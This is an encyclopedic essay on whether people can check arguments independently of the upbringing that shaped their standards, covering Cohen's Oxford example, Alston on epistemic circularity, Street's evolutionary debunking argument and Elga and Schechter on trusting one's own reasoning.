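# Whether one can check an argument independently of the influences that shaped one's own standards

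## What it means to check an argument with standards one did not choose

Most people hold some of their beliefs about politics, religion, morality and even technical matters partly because of where they grew up, who taught them and who they spent time with. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and rational belief, asks how a person should respond to learning this. A common answer, the merits reply, is "I judged it on the merits." A person who gives this reply claims to have made a direct check, which means examining the argument's premises and steps without relying on facts about who produced it or why anyone believes it. But the same upbringing or schooling may also have shaped the person's sense of what a good argument looks like. Such doubts are old, but much of the recent discussion goes back to a story that the political philosopher G. A. Cohen told about himself.

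### Cohen at Oxford

In 1961 Cohen was about to leave McGill University in Montreal and could do his graduate work in philosophy at either Harvard or Oxford. One of his teachers urged Harvard, arguing that its Willard Van Orman Quine was a far better philosopher than Oxford's A. J. Ayer. Cohen had no view about that. He recalls in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (Cohen 2000) that he picked Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed much more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts.

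At Oxford, Cohen learned to ask whether a claim was analytic or synthetic. An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true solely because of what its words mean. A synthetic truth depends on something more, as "all bachelors are tetchy and demanding" would if it were true. When a visitor made a grand claim, such as that man is distant from being, Oxford students were quick to ask which kind of claim it was, and if the visitor couldn't answer, the discussion was over. In his second year, Cohen read Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", which denies that anyone can sort truths in this way. He did not want Quine to be right, but he also did not want to believe anything merely because he wanted to. He worked hard at the arguments, read several of Quine's critics and an article or two more friendly to Quine, and decided that Quine's arguments were not good.

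Cohen studied the analytic/synthetic distinction conscientiously and came to accept it. But people of his generation who studied at Harvard mostly reject it, while those who studied at Oxford mostly accept it. He could not believe that each group had just happened to reach its teachers' opinion through independent reasoning. He thought that in each place the local reasons had gained persuasiveness from the people who presented them. So in some sense he believed in the distinction because he studied at Oxford. He called this "disturbing", since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

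Cohen grants from the start that he examined the arguments. When he says that people believe something "because" of their upbringing, he means beliefs that have survived reflection, and he does not deny that the believers have grounds. Upbringing explains why one person believes *p* rather than *q* while another believes *q* rather than *p*. Gilbert Harman, whom Cohen names as someone who rejects the analytic/synthetic distinction, had examined the arguments too. Since both men examined them, Cohen cannot use that fact to explain why they reached opposite conclusions or to determine which of them judged well. For that he would have to add that he examined the arguments *better*. His evidence that he did is mostly that Quine's arguments strike him as weak, and they would strike him as weak if Oxford had trained him to find them so, whether or not they are.

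Cohen considers the possibility that Oxford philosophers may have had a deeper case for the distinction than Harvard students ever heard. This does not reassure him, because he can be pretty sure that Harvard philosophers had an equally deep case against it.

### Arguments met, verdicts reached, standards applied

Later writers tend to simplify the story. In Vavova's version in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), the two groups of philosophers knew all the same arguments. Cohen's own account is less strict on this point, as his remark about the deeper case shows. The difference matters because a school can influence its students in more than one way. It can determine which arguments they meet, sway their verdict on a particular argument, or shape their epistemic standards, meaning their whole way of turning evidence into belief. These standards include a person's priors (the probabilities they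 give to claims before taking a particular piece of evidence into account) and the weight they give to simplicity, intuition or expert opinion. In Vavova's example, one person ranks explanatory power above simplicity and another ranks simplicity higher, so they may accept different theories on the same evidence.

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) fills in Cohen's story in two ways that show most clearly the difference between a biased verdict and an altered standard. In "Same Standards", Harvard and Oxford teach identical standards, but students at each university violate them by trusting the local experts too much. A Harvard student, for example, accepts reasoning from Quine that is defective by the student's own standards. In "Different Standards", each university teaches its own fundamental standards, and the students apply them perfectly.

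An example shows how much one can check directly in each case. Suppose a student wants to know whether new streetlights reduced burglaries in her town, as all her teachers think.

- Her teachers never mentioned that burglaries also fell in a neighbouring town with no new lights. Once she looks further afield and finds the figures, she can take them into account.
- She has the figures, but she accepted her favourite teacher's comparison of a December with a June, although she herself holds that one should compare like months with like. If she goes through the comparison again slowly, her own rule will expose the mistake.
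- She has all the figures and has made no slip. But her teachers taught her to prefer an explanation with one cause to an explanation with three, even where the three fit the numbers somewhat better. She goes through everything again and gets streetlights again, because the preference is at work in the second reading as much as in the first.

In the last case, she might still notice the preference and ask whether single-cause explanations of crime have held up in the past. But she must then decide which of them did hold up, and where the record is unclear, the same preference will incline her to count too many successes. Her other standards may help her correct for this, but they help least when the same influence shaped both them and the preference.

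The political theorist Brian Barry put a similar disagreement to Cohen as an objection. Two people see the same play and agree on its good and bad features, but differ over how much each feature matters. Neither seems irrational for keeping his opinion, so Barry concluded that Cohen was asking too much of rational belief. Cohen replied that it depends on how the two explain their difference. Each can comfortably keep his opinion if he thinks his own judgment is generally superior, but doing so becomes peculiar if both attribute the difference only to background. The reply seems right but incomplete, because a playgoer who concludes that his judgment is superior relies on the same sensibility that is in dispute. Much the same holds in ethics. Sher (2001) stresses in *But I Could Be Wrong* that a sufficiently different upbringing would have given a person different habits of moral judgment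 as well as different moral beliefs.

### Whether the steps follow and whether the premises are plausible

One part of a direct check, testing whether a conclusion follows from given premises, escapes the difficulty, or very nearly does, because it is a matter of form. A proof checker, a computer program that tests each step of a formalised argument against fixed rules, will return the same result at Oxford and at Harvard.

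Philosophers have tried this on a highly contentious argument, the logician Kurt Gödel's proof, from axioms about "positive" properties, that a God-like being necessarily exists. In 2014 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel-Paleo formalised Dana Scott's variant of the proof and verified it with automated theorem provers, as *Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* recounts. A prover also found that the axioms of Gödel's own version contradict one another, a fault that Scott's variant had repaired without anyone realising it. The work also showed that a weaker logic of necessity and possibility was enough for the proof, so a reader has to grant less about the rules.

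An atheist can accept every step of the argument without having to believe in God, because they can reject an axiom, such as the one that existing necessarily is a positive property. The program cannot be used to settle whether that axiom is true, so both parties have to rely on their priors and on their sense of which intuitions deserve trust.

The quarrel over analyticity is mostly of this second kind. Quine objected that attempts to define "analytic" rely on notions, such as sameness of meaning, that need explaining just as much. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson, whose reply helped Cohen reach his conclusion, thought this demand for a definition was too strict. The two sides disagree mainly about how clear a concept must be before one uses it, and a student picks up this sort of standard from teachers without ever having seen an argument for it.

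### Using a standard to vouch for itself

Someone who asks whether her own standards are any good has to use at least some of them to answer. Epistemic circularity is relying on a faculty or standard to show that it is reliable. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) works out what is and is not wrong with doing this.

Alston's main example is sense perception. Suppose someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and Alston checks the report by looking. He does this for a large sample of such reports, finds that 97% of them are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. But every entry in his record came from looking. Sending somebody else or installing a camera would not help, because someone still has to look, either out of the window or at the photographs. Even if ecology were so advanced that one could infer the goldfinch without seeing it, the inference would rest on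 earlier observations.

This differs from what Alston calls logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. The premises here concern only birds and trees and what people believed about them, but the investigator assumes *in practice* that perception is reliable, by trusting what he sees.

For the most part, Alston does not condemn the procedure. If a perceptual belief is justified so long as it arises from experience in the usual way and the believer has no overriding reason to the contrary, nobody needs to establish beforehand that perception is reliable. The premises are already justified, and the inference can pass that justification on to the conclusion. The argument still cannot rationally persuade someone who doubts perception even in practice, since that person will not grant the premises. Nor can anyone achieve what Alston calls full reflective justification,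 in which each premise has its own supporting argument, because those arguments soon take the reliability claim for granted. He compares this to tying things down with rope. One can secure any particular belief as firmly as one likes, but one cannot also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

Cohen's examination of Quine is not in itself epistemically circular, because its conclusion is about analyticity and not about his own reliability. It becomes circular when he offers the result as proof that Oxford did not harm his judgment. Alston's lenient verdict also holds only if there is no overriding reason to the contrary. Nobody has met a второй population that regularly sees the opposite of what everyone else sees, but Cohen has met something rather like it at Harvard, where philosophers reach the opposite judgment about analyticity.

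### What kind of discovery this is

Vavova defines an irrelevant influence on a person's belief as a factor that has influenced the belief but does not bear on whether it is true. The same factor can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Being born in San Francisco may have affected Elise's opinions about gay rights without bearing on their truth, but it does bear on the truth of anyone's belief about where she was born. The definition leaves open whether irrelevant influences do any harm. Schechter's *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation* uses a narrower definition, which also requires that the factor have no bearing on whether the person has evidence for the belief. Under this definition, a university that only gave a student a good article would not be an irrelevant influence on what the student concluded from it, though a university that shaped the student's standards still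 might be.

Learning of such an influence can give a person higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she has judged the evidence on a question, rather than evidence about the question itself. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* gives the example of someone who draws a confident conclusion from statistical data and is then told that she is bad at statistical thinking. The data have not changed, but she has a new reason to doubt her interpretation of them. The split between Harvard and Oxford is a similar case. It is not evidence about meaning and truth, and it affects no premise in "Two Dogmas", but it may well be evidence about how Cohen and his fellow students read the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that "higher-order *import*" is the stricter term, because a single fact can bear on several subjects in different ways. For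 a historian of philosophy, for example, the same split is ordinary evidence about universities.

A debunking argument gives the origin of a belief as a reason to doubt it. The philosopher Roger White pointed out in 2010 that someone making such an argument can claim either of two things. The first is that the belief's cause left it unjustified from the start. If a hypnotist planted in someone the belief that Portland is the capital of Maine, and the person has no other grounds for it, the belief was unjustified before anyone mentioned the hypnotist. The second is that *discovering* the cause removes a justification the belief used to have. A student who trusts a respectable biology textbook reasonably believes what it says until she learns that the book is badly out of date.

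The merits reply has some force against the charge that Cohen never had any justification, since he can point to his hard work on the arguments. It has much less force against the other charge, because that work gave him any justification he had, and the discovery is a reason to wonder how well he did it.

### The puzzle

Cohen condensed his worry into three premises:

1. A person who knows that she has no good reason to prefer *p* to its rival *q* is not rational in preferring it.
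2. She has no good reason to prefer *p* if she cannot justifiably think her grounds for it better than other people's grounds for *q*.
3. Many people who believe what they grew up believing can be brought to see that upbringing, and no superiority in their grounds, is what separates them from their rivals.

Cohen's argument implies that many thoughtful people are irrational in some of their central convictions. He was not sure that the argument is sound. He found its premises hard to fault but its conclusion hard to accept, and he ended by dismissing his reflections as "morose meanderings". He did show that people can't avoid the problem by giving up religion and heated politics and keeping to technical subjects, since it also arises for the analytic/synthetic distinction, which is highly technical.

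The argument also threatens beliefs in general, because every belief reflects some irrelevant influence. Vavova observes that if this alone were enough to undermine a belief, hardly any would survive. But some of these influences must matter. Otherwise, the person with the planted belief about Portland could learn about the hypnotist and reasonably go on believing it. Vavova distinguishes the cases by whether discovering the influence gives someone evidence of error.

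Cohen and Sher both suggest a simpler distinction. Someone who believes that the earth is round would have thought it flat if flat-earthers had raised her. Cohen says that this need not give her pause, because she can reasonably call her grounds overwhelming. Similarly, Sher says that he would blame disease on spirits if he had the background of societies that do, but that he can see why his own background is better. The Catholics and Presbyterians Cohen has in mind cannot claim such an advantage over each other, and many would admit it.

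The line is clear enough for microbes and the shape of the earth. It is much less clear in the dispute between Quine and Strawson, where grounds that look decisive to one side look feeble to the other. What a person counts as decisive depends partly on the standards their teachers gave them. Cohen could at least compare himself with people who had gone to Harvard. Sharon Street's 2006 argument about evolution and value concerns an influence on everyone's evaluative standards, so there is no group without that influence to use for comparison.

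## 2006: Street on reflection that uses materials shaped by evolution

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) argues that value realists cannot explain how natural selection's influence on human values relates to the truths about value they believe in. Realists hold that what is valuable does not depend on what anyone values. In Street's example, a realist thinks Hitler was morally depraved whatever stance anybody takes towards him, now or after reflection. An antirealist can agree that a person may be wrong about what she has reason to do, since her other attitudes may count against that judgment. But the antirealist denies that any truth about value is independent of the whole set of attitudes that people hold or would hold on reflection.

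Street begins by arguing that we should expect natural selection to have favoured some evaluative tendencies over others. Creatures that saw a threat to their lives as a reason to approach it, or kinship as a reason to attack, would soon have died out. The judgments common across cultures largely fit this expectation. People tend to think that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return kindness. Hardly anyone thinks that altruists deserve punishment. Street adds that chimpanzees seem to feel some of the same inclinations, such as to help another chimpanzee that has groomed them.

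Street thinks selection worked directly on crude tendencies to feel that something calls for a response, as a bird perhaps feels a pull towards feeding its young. These tendencies have in turn influenced what people judge, but she does not think anyone inherits a belief such as "one ought to help those who help you". Differences over beliefs of that kind are probably due mostly to culture or upbringing. If humans had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, their considered moral judgments would presumably be quite different. Street admits that the biology is speculative, and she argues only for what follows for philosophy if the facts are roughly like this.

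### Two answers open to the realist

A realist who accepts the biology has to say whether selection had anything to do with the independent truths about value. If she says it did not, Street argues, then letting selection form one's values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, since wind and tides don't tend to push boats where their owners want to go. Some human judgments about value might likewise happen to be true, but so many different judgments are logically possible that most of the ones people actually make would probably be false. Roger White disputed the Bermuda analogy in 2010.

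The realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive truths about value, which Street calls the tracking account. Derek Parfit put a version of it to her in correspondence: just as selection gave cheetahs their speed and giraffes their long necks, it may have given humans an ability to respond to reasons. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks it is a worse explanation than what she calls the adaptive link account. On that account, evaluative judgments helped our ancestors by linking circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who judged that they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more offspring. This explanation does not depend on whether the judgment was true.

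The adaptive link account is simpler because it needs no independent truths about value. It also explains more clearly why the judgments were advantageous. Noticing fires is obviously useful, because an animal that fails to notice one may burn to death. But an irreducibly normative truth cannot physically harm an animal that fails to notice it, and many truths, such as those about very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, are of no use to most organisms. Finally, the adaptive link account explains tendencies that the tracking account cannot, such as people's inclination to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This inclination makes sense if it was advantageous to help relatives and those likely to return the favour, but a realist who considers it mistaken can hardly say that people have it because it is correct.

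Street rejects the tracking account as bad science. She rejects the other answer because it leads to the conclusion that most of our evaluative judgments are false, which she finds "far-fetched". She blames realism for the problem, because if truths about value depend on what people value, there is no lucky coincidence to explain. On this view, people know that breaking one's bones is bad. Selection led them to regard it as bad, and the judgment holds up when they compare it with their other values. Street therefore concludes that value realism is false, not that nobody knows what is valuable.

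### The compass and the tools

A realist who denies any relation between selection and truth can object that people have argued about ethics for thousands of years and have abandoned many judgments that once seemed natural. The realist concludes that careful reflection can correct for selection, as a compass and a little steering can correct for wind and tide. This objection amounts to the merits reply on behalf of the whole species. Street grants that reflection has greatly influenced what people value and that any full explanation of their judgments would have to mention it.

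Street thinks the objector is wrong about how reflection works. A person reflects on values by assessing some of her evaluative judgments in terms of others, which she has to hold fixed at least for the time being. She cannot stand apart from all of them and sort the true from the false "as if with the aid of some uncontaminated tool", as the objection requires. So if the judgments with which human reflection began were thoroughly contaminated, the tools of reflection were equally contaminated, since they are always a subset of those judgments. Street concludes that all our reflection over the ages has used one set of mostly mistaken judgments to assess another. That will bring nobody closer to evaluative truth, any more than "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools" will bring anyone closer to purity.

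A compass helps a sailor correct course because the wind that pushes the ship doesn't move the needle. Street in effect claims that ethical reflection has no such independent check, because evolution also shaped the evaluative judgments we reflect with.

She supports this by citing wide agreement that ethics has only one method, reflective equilibrium, a name that John Rawls made standard. One starts with judgments about particular cases and with general principles, looks for conflicts among them, and revises whatever seems less secure until they fit each other and the facts. Suppose a man believes that one must always keep a promise. On his way to meet a friend as promised, he finds an injured cyclist whom nobody else can help. He is surer that he should stay with the cyclist than that promises always bind, so he weakens the principle to allow for emergencies. The weaker principle may clash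 with another judgment, and then he has to revise again. He may have to give up any of his judgments, but he can do so only by relying on others. A direct check of a moral view consists of this process. If Street is right, a realist who denies any relation between selection and truth cannot use the merits reply to defend human values as a whole.

Street's claim that reflection uses contaminated materials applies only to a realist who denies any relation between evolutionary influences and evaluative truth, and only if most of the judgments used in reflection are wrong. Street accepts in a note that people's other values lead them to reject the habit of treating outsiders worse. For an antirealist this is a correction, because a judgment is mistaken if it does not hold up against the person's other values. The realist who denies any relation can say only that people have replaced one doubtful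 judgment with another.

### Whether moral reflection can be autonomous

William FitzPatrick denies that the tools of moral reflection are only a part of what evolution supplied. He thinks moral reflection can be autonomous, meaning that people can follow standards internal to a developed method of inquiry without natural selection dictating the content of their thoughts, as they seem to do in mathematics. FitzPatrick's *Debunking evolutionary debunking of ethical realism* (2015) uses the example of the Taliban's treatment of girls. People who condemn it will say that it is cruel, unjust and demeaning. FitzPatrick thinks they plausibly believe it is wrong because they have grasped that these features make it wrong. If so, the moral facts help explain the belief.

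In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, McKay (2023) asks where people got the idea that such features make an action wrong. If they got it from earlier reflection, that reflection needed some idea of what makes actions wrong, and the same question arises. McKay argues that the regress can end only in intuitions people have before they reflect, and evolution shaped those intuitions. FitzPatrick says that emotionally laden experience puts people in touch with moral properties, and that the right training can free their emotions from evolutionary influence. McKay replies that our emotional dispositions are part of our evolutionary heritage if anything is, and that nobody could tell which training is right without already having some grasp of moral truth.

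McKay compares the moral thinker to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data. Careful thought will not make the data accurate. The scientist might correct it using other knowledge, but if all moral thinking goes back to intuition, the moral thinker has no other source to use. FitzPatrick objects that this "garbage in, garbage out" argument assumes that our moral beliefs are mostly garbage, which is the point in dispute. McKay answers that it assumes only that the *inputs* to reflection are probably misleading, whereas FitzPatrick is defending the outputs. This answers the charge of circularity, but the claim about the inputs is still a large one, and Vavova had already questioned in 2014 whether anyone could support such a claim without relying on moral beliefs.

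Thomas Nagel and Parfit resist Street's argument in other ways. In a passage quoted in Vavova's *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (2014), Nagel reverses Street's inference. He argues that since moral realism is true, the Darwinian account of moral judgment must be false, whatever the scientific consensus. Vavova objects that a person can be certain that kicking puppies is wrong without being certain that it would be wrong whatever anyone's attitudes were. Nagel's argument depends on the second claim, which, unlike the first, is not obvious.

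Parfit suggests that some beliefs about value are intrinsically credible, and that finding a belief intrinsically credible can help to justify it if we know that such beliefs are more likely to be true. Vavova compares this to a man who is told by his optometrist that he is colour-blind and insists that he can sometimes just tell what colour a thing is. Selection would have made certain beliefs seem credible even if they were false, so pointing to their credibility does not answer Street. The comparison is perhaps a little generous to Street, since an optometrist can test a patient on cards whose colours are known, and nobody has an equivalent test for beliefs about value. But Parfit's reply still requires us to know that credibility is a guide to truth, which Street's argument puts in doubt.

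### Looking for clean tools

Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, considers whether people could check the judgments that evolution shaped against some that it did not. The main evidence that selection produced a judgment is that holding it helped people survive and reproduce, so a judgment that gave no such help probably came from somewhere else. Michael Huemer proposes formal principles, such as that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Shafer-Landau points out that these principles say too little to support any particular judgment about what is good. He suggests adding judgments in favor of concern for distant peoples and future generations, kindness to small animals, and speaking truth to power.

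Street's defenders can reply that even these judgments grew out of sympathy and a disposition to reciprocate, which were both useful. Shafer-Landau answers that they would have to show this for each such judgment. If they just insist that an evolutionary explanation must exist, even where a judgment brings no advantage, their claim may become untestable.

McKay's objection seems more serious. He argues that if selection did not shape an intuition, that counts against it, because selection is what sorts reliable capacities from unreliable ones. An intuition that arose by accident has not been sorted this way. One that spread through a culture may have spread because it made the people who held it richer, more numerous or better at conquest. So showing that a judgment escaped one bad influence does not show that it is reliable.

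Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have also argued that some moral claims, such as "cruelty is wrong", are true simply because of the concepts involved, so anyone who understands these claims can know they are true without relying on moral intuition. McKay answers that a concept alone rarely shows that anything fits it. Understanding the concept of a mermaid is enough to know that any mermaid has a tail, but not that mermaids exist. Even if wrongness is part of the concept of cruelty, one still has to find out whether any real action is cruel in that sense.

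### Which errors reflection can expose

Even without clean tools, however, people can find some of their errors by comparing contaminated judgments with one another. Suppose a woman believes three things:

- Equal suffering gives equal reason to help, whoever is suffering.
- A foreigner's suffering gives less reason to help than a compatriot's.
- In the present famine, a certain foreigner and a certain compatriot are suffering equally.

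At least one of these beliefs must be false, wherever she got them. She can discover this by logic, which Street's 2006 argument does not challenge because it concerns reasons for action, not reasons for belief. But she cannot use logic alone to decide which belief to give up. If she keeps the first because it seems more secure, she is again relying on the contaminated fund of evaluative judgments. Someone else could restore consistency by deciding that suffering matters less when it happens to foreigners.

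In other cases there is no inconsistency to find. The judgment that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers' children fits well with common views about loyalty and about parents who neglect their families. If every child had an equal claim on every adult, independently of what anyone thinks, many of these judgments would be false, but they could still be consistent with one another. Reflective creatures descended from something like bees might have an equally consistent set of judgments in which killing unproductive males is a duty. At most one of the two sets can match a truth that is independent of both, and checking for consistency will not show which one does, if either.

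The difference depends largely on whether the errors are scattered or shared. If ten thermometers are each wrong in a different way, their readings will differ, and one can find the worst by comparing it with the rest, provided that most are nearly right. If the factory printed all ten scales three degrees too low, the readings will match. McKay's scientist might be able to use data with scattered errors, but he could not use data with a shared error unless he had something else to compare it with. For a realist who denies any relation between selection and truth, human values resemble the factory's thermometers, since they are mostly wrong and have a common cause. Cohen was probably better off, because Oxford had shaped only some of his standards and he could use the others to examine them, though he could not be sure which ones it had shaped.

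If one thermometer in a batch is known to be accurate, it can be used to correct the others. Vavova makes a similar point about Street's argument, which she says works only if we may not take any basic moral beliefs for granted. David Enoch, for example, assumes that survival is generally good. On that assumption, selection pushed our ancestors towards at least one truth by pushing them to value survival, and reflection might use that truth to correct other judgments. But Street's argument also calls into question the belief that survival is good, so the dispute becomes whether Enoch may assume it.

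### Reasons for belief

Street's 2006 argument does not challenge factual beliefs, because to explain why it helped our ancestors to form beliefs about fires and predators, we have to assume there were fires and predators. It does not challenge standards of evidence either, and Street relies on some of these when she prefers the adaptive link account for its simplicity and clarity. In a note, she imagines an alien investigator who has entirely different values from ours but becomes an antirealist for the same reasons she does. She assumes that the alien shares our judgments about what counts as a reason to believe something, but admits that this is a complication, because she thinks her dilemma applies to reasons for belief too.

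She made that extension in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009). We think that if all the tigers met so far were carnivorous, this is a reason to believe that the next one will be too. Street asks whether the fact is a reason because of our evaluative attitudes or independently of them, not whether the induction works. The article opens with Quine's remark that creatures who are always wrong in their inductions tend to die before they reproduce, which suggests that surviving creatures should be fairly good at induction.

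Selim Berker's Harvard handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out Street's argument step by step. Many critics thought they could refute her 2006 paper by showing that its argument also applied to reasons for belief, since antirealism about those reasons is, in the handout's words, "crazy talk". Street accepts that it applies and defends antirealism about reasons for belief, though only inductive ones. She distinguishes the claim that a fact makes *p* more likely from the claim that this makes the fact a reason to believe *p*.

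Street's character Ben agrees that the conditions on the moon make intelligent life there unlikely, but he counts only considerations about what is amusing as reasons for belief, and he says that there is intelligent life on the moon. Street thinks that Ben does not believe this, because believing something is partly treating considerations that bear on its truth as reasons for or against it. If so, evidence gives people reasons because of an attitude that every believer already has. A realist who rejects this account of belief faces Street's dilemma again, since she must say whether natural selection tracked independent truths about reasons for belief. A realist who says that likelihood is itself an independent normative matter faces it too.

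Berker objects that Ben might follow the evidence when he does philosophy and still sincerely believe that the facts about the moon give nobody a reason to think it uninhabited. This would be a real but mistaken belief about reasons, and Street's argument requires such a mistake to be impossible. Evers's *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) also concludes that neither side of the dilemma poses much of a problem for realists.

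Even if Street is right about reasons for belief, people can go on using evidence as before, just as they can go on thinking that broken bones are bad. The more practical question is which standards of evidence have been tested for reliability to some extent. McKay thinks that mathematics and science start from sound materials, because primates who were bad at arithmetic or missed causal regularities died sooner. This is plausible for counting and avoiding tigers, but much less reassuring about standards that never affected anyone's survival, such as those that divided Quine from Grice and Strawson.

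## 2008 to 2010: Elga and White on trusting one's reasoning from within

Realists who wanted to answer Street mostly looked for something evolution had not distorted, which people could use to check the rest of their values. Elga and White, who wrote about cases like Cohen's, argued instead that a person can sometimes go on trusting her own reasoning even though she has no separate means of checking it. Elga argued for this in a conference talk in June 2008, and White (2010) defended a similar view at greater length in *You just believe that because*. Together, their arguments are the best defence of the merits reply.

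### The pilot's calculation

A person may learn that something irrelevant influenced her belief. Elga argues that whether this should make her less confident depends on whether the influence put her at risk of breaking her own standards for reasoning. By standards he means her beliefs about good and bad ways to reason, so evidence that she has broken them is evidence that some of her beliefs conflict with others.

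Elga's main example is hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment. A pilot works out whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and becomes confident that she does. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia. Elga says she should now be much less confident in her answer, even if the altitude has not impaired her and her calculation is flawless. Hypoxia is so dangerous because a pilot who has it may not notice. A pilots' journal he quotes warns that she can feel more confident and relaxed than usual. He adds, half-jokingly, that if graduate schools make students too trusting of the local experts, the American Philosophical Association should send new students the same warning.

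Checking her reasoning on its merits does not help the pilot, because she would be going through the figures again while still short of oxygen. She would do better to descend first, or to radio the figures to somebody on the ground.

Cohen is in the pilot's position if Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards and their students violate them out of deference to their teachers. But if each university teaches its own standards and its students apply them perfectly, Elga claims that learning about Oxford's influence gives Cohen no special reason to doubt his reasoning, because it gives him no reason to think he has reasoned in a way he himself considers bad. Elga expects readers to resist this claim and admits that he too would find the discovery unsettling, so he tries to explain the feeling without conceding that it is a reason to change one's mind.

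### Chance of error and possibility of error

Elga thinks the unease comes from an argument he calls Chance of Error. The Harvard and Oxford views of the analytic/synthetic distinction differ so much that at most one of them can be justified. The student therefore had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified view. He has no independent reason to think that he got lucky, so he can't reasonably be confident that he did.

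Elga compares this with a much older and more general argument, which he calls Possibility of Error. Some possible sets of beliefs are coherent and stable, and look fine from the inside, yet are unjustified. Nobody has an independent reason to think their own beliefs are not like this, so it would be unreasonable to be confident that they are not.

Both arguments rely on the step from "I have no independent reason to think so" to "it would be unreasonable for me to be confident of it". Elga does not know how to block that step, but he says that blocking it in the general argument would also block it in the student's. If nobody can block it, everyone's confidence was already unreasonable before they heard anything about Oxford. Either way, the news about graduate school makes an old sceptical worry more vivid but no stronger.

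I think the weak point is the claim that one remedy must work for both, and it is easiest to see outside philosophy.

A woman who takes an aspirin usually hasn't checked that the pill is aspirin, and this seems reasonable. But if the pharmacist calls to say that half of yesterday's bottles contained something else, she should put the pill down. She lacks an independent check in both cases, but only in the second does she know of a definite and high chance of error. So a reply to the sceptic might work for the first case but not the second. Vavova later based her account on this difference between possible and probable error.

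One can also resist Chance of Error by denying that at most one of the two views can be justified. Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) defends permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes rationally support more than one conclusion. Otherwise, there would be an exact number of black ravens one must observe before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black, and it is hard to see how being rational would reveal whether that number was 28. On Schoenfield's version, what a person should believe depends partly on her epistemic standards, and more than one set of standards is reasonable. A student who learns that Oxford gave him one reasonable set and that Harvard would have given him another has not learned that he was at risk of being irrational.

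He may still have been at risk of being wrong. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, two reasonable standards that give opposite verdicts cannot both lead to it, and Vavova points out that an influence can be evidence that a belief is false as well as that it is irrational. Schoenfield can answer that each student thinks his own standards are a good guide to truth, and so does not regard his belief as arbitrary. But the student is then still trusting his standards from within, which is what Elga set out to defend.

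### The coin toss overnight

Elga considers a case that seems to count heavily against his view. While you slept, somebody tossed a coin. If it landed tails, they put your brain in a vat and fed it exactly the experiences you would otherwise have had. Elga agrees that it would be feeble to reply, "How lucky I am that it landed heads!", and that you should be seriously uncertain whether you are in the vat. He therefore has to explain why a student may say that he was lucky to be sent to the good university.

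He answers that people can step back from how things look, as they do when they put on tinted glasses or read the warning on a car's side mirror that objects may be closer than they appear. They treat the appearance as an input and correct it. They can't do the same with a judgment that already takes everything into account, because they have no further judgment with which to correct it.

Elga supports this with the story of Jill, who believes in God, and her twin brother Jack, who does not. Their parents confess that when the twins were infants, they tossed a coin to decide which twin would get a drug that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive and which would get a drug with the opposite effect. They show Jill the drugs and a film of the toss, and she finds her name in an old newspaper report of it. Clearly she should believe them. But if it were never reasonable to stand behind one's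 judgments while thinking that a coin toss had determined how one would make them, Jill could not reasonably accept the confession, however good the evidence, because accepting it is also a judgment. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that it is sometimes reasonable to say of one's considered judgments, "I got lucky."

The argument shows that Jill must stand behind some judgment, but it is less clear that she may stand behind a *confident* one about God. After watching the film, she might decide that she has no idea whether God exists. This would also be a considered judgment, and she could hold it while fully accepting the facts about what her parents did. Elga allows that her opinion may change when she hears the news, and says that it should if the treatment put her at risk of reasoning badly by her own standards. So the absurdity he describes rules out doubting everything at once, but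 not a good deal of doubt about the one subject the treatment affected.

### Schechter on luck that nothing explains

Schechter, who commented on Elga's talk at the conference, first points out that Elga's view would undercut arguments well beyond the ones Elga discusses. Mathematical platonists believe that numbers exist outside space and time and have no causes or effects. A well-known objection, which goes back to Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field, is that platonists cannot explain how mathematicians come to have mostly true beliefs about numbers. On Elga's view, a platonist could answer that it was luck and have no reason to be less confident in platonism or in her mathematics, so long as mathematicians follow their own standards. A value realist could give Street the same answer. Schechter does not count this as a refutation, but he thinks one would need a very good reason to dismiss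 all these arguments as worthless.

His main objection is that Elga leaves out a kind of case. A person may have followed her standards perfectly when she formed a belief, yet those same standards may tell her to become less confident once she learns of an irrelevant influence on it.

Schechter thinks that many people's standards are actually like this, because of how people choose between theories. Some facts are striking and call for an explanation, and a theory is worse if it treats them as accidents. That people are mostly right about a subject is one of these facts. Someone who discovers that she could be right about it only by accident can relieve the strain in three ways:

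- She can look for an explanation after all, and give up the idea that her reliability is an accident.
- She can decide that being reliable about this subject is not so striking.
- She can become less sure that she is reliable, and with that less sure of what she believes about the subject.

Often she will feel some pressure to do all of these, so some of it will fall on her original belief.

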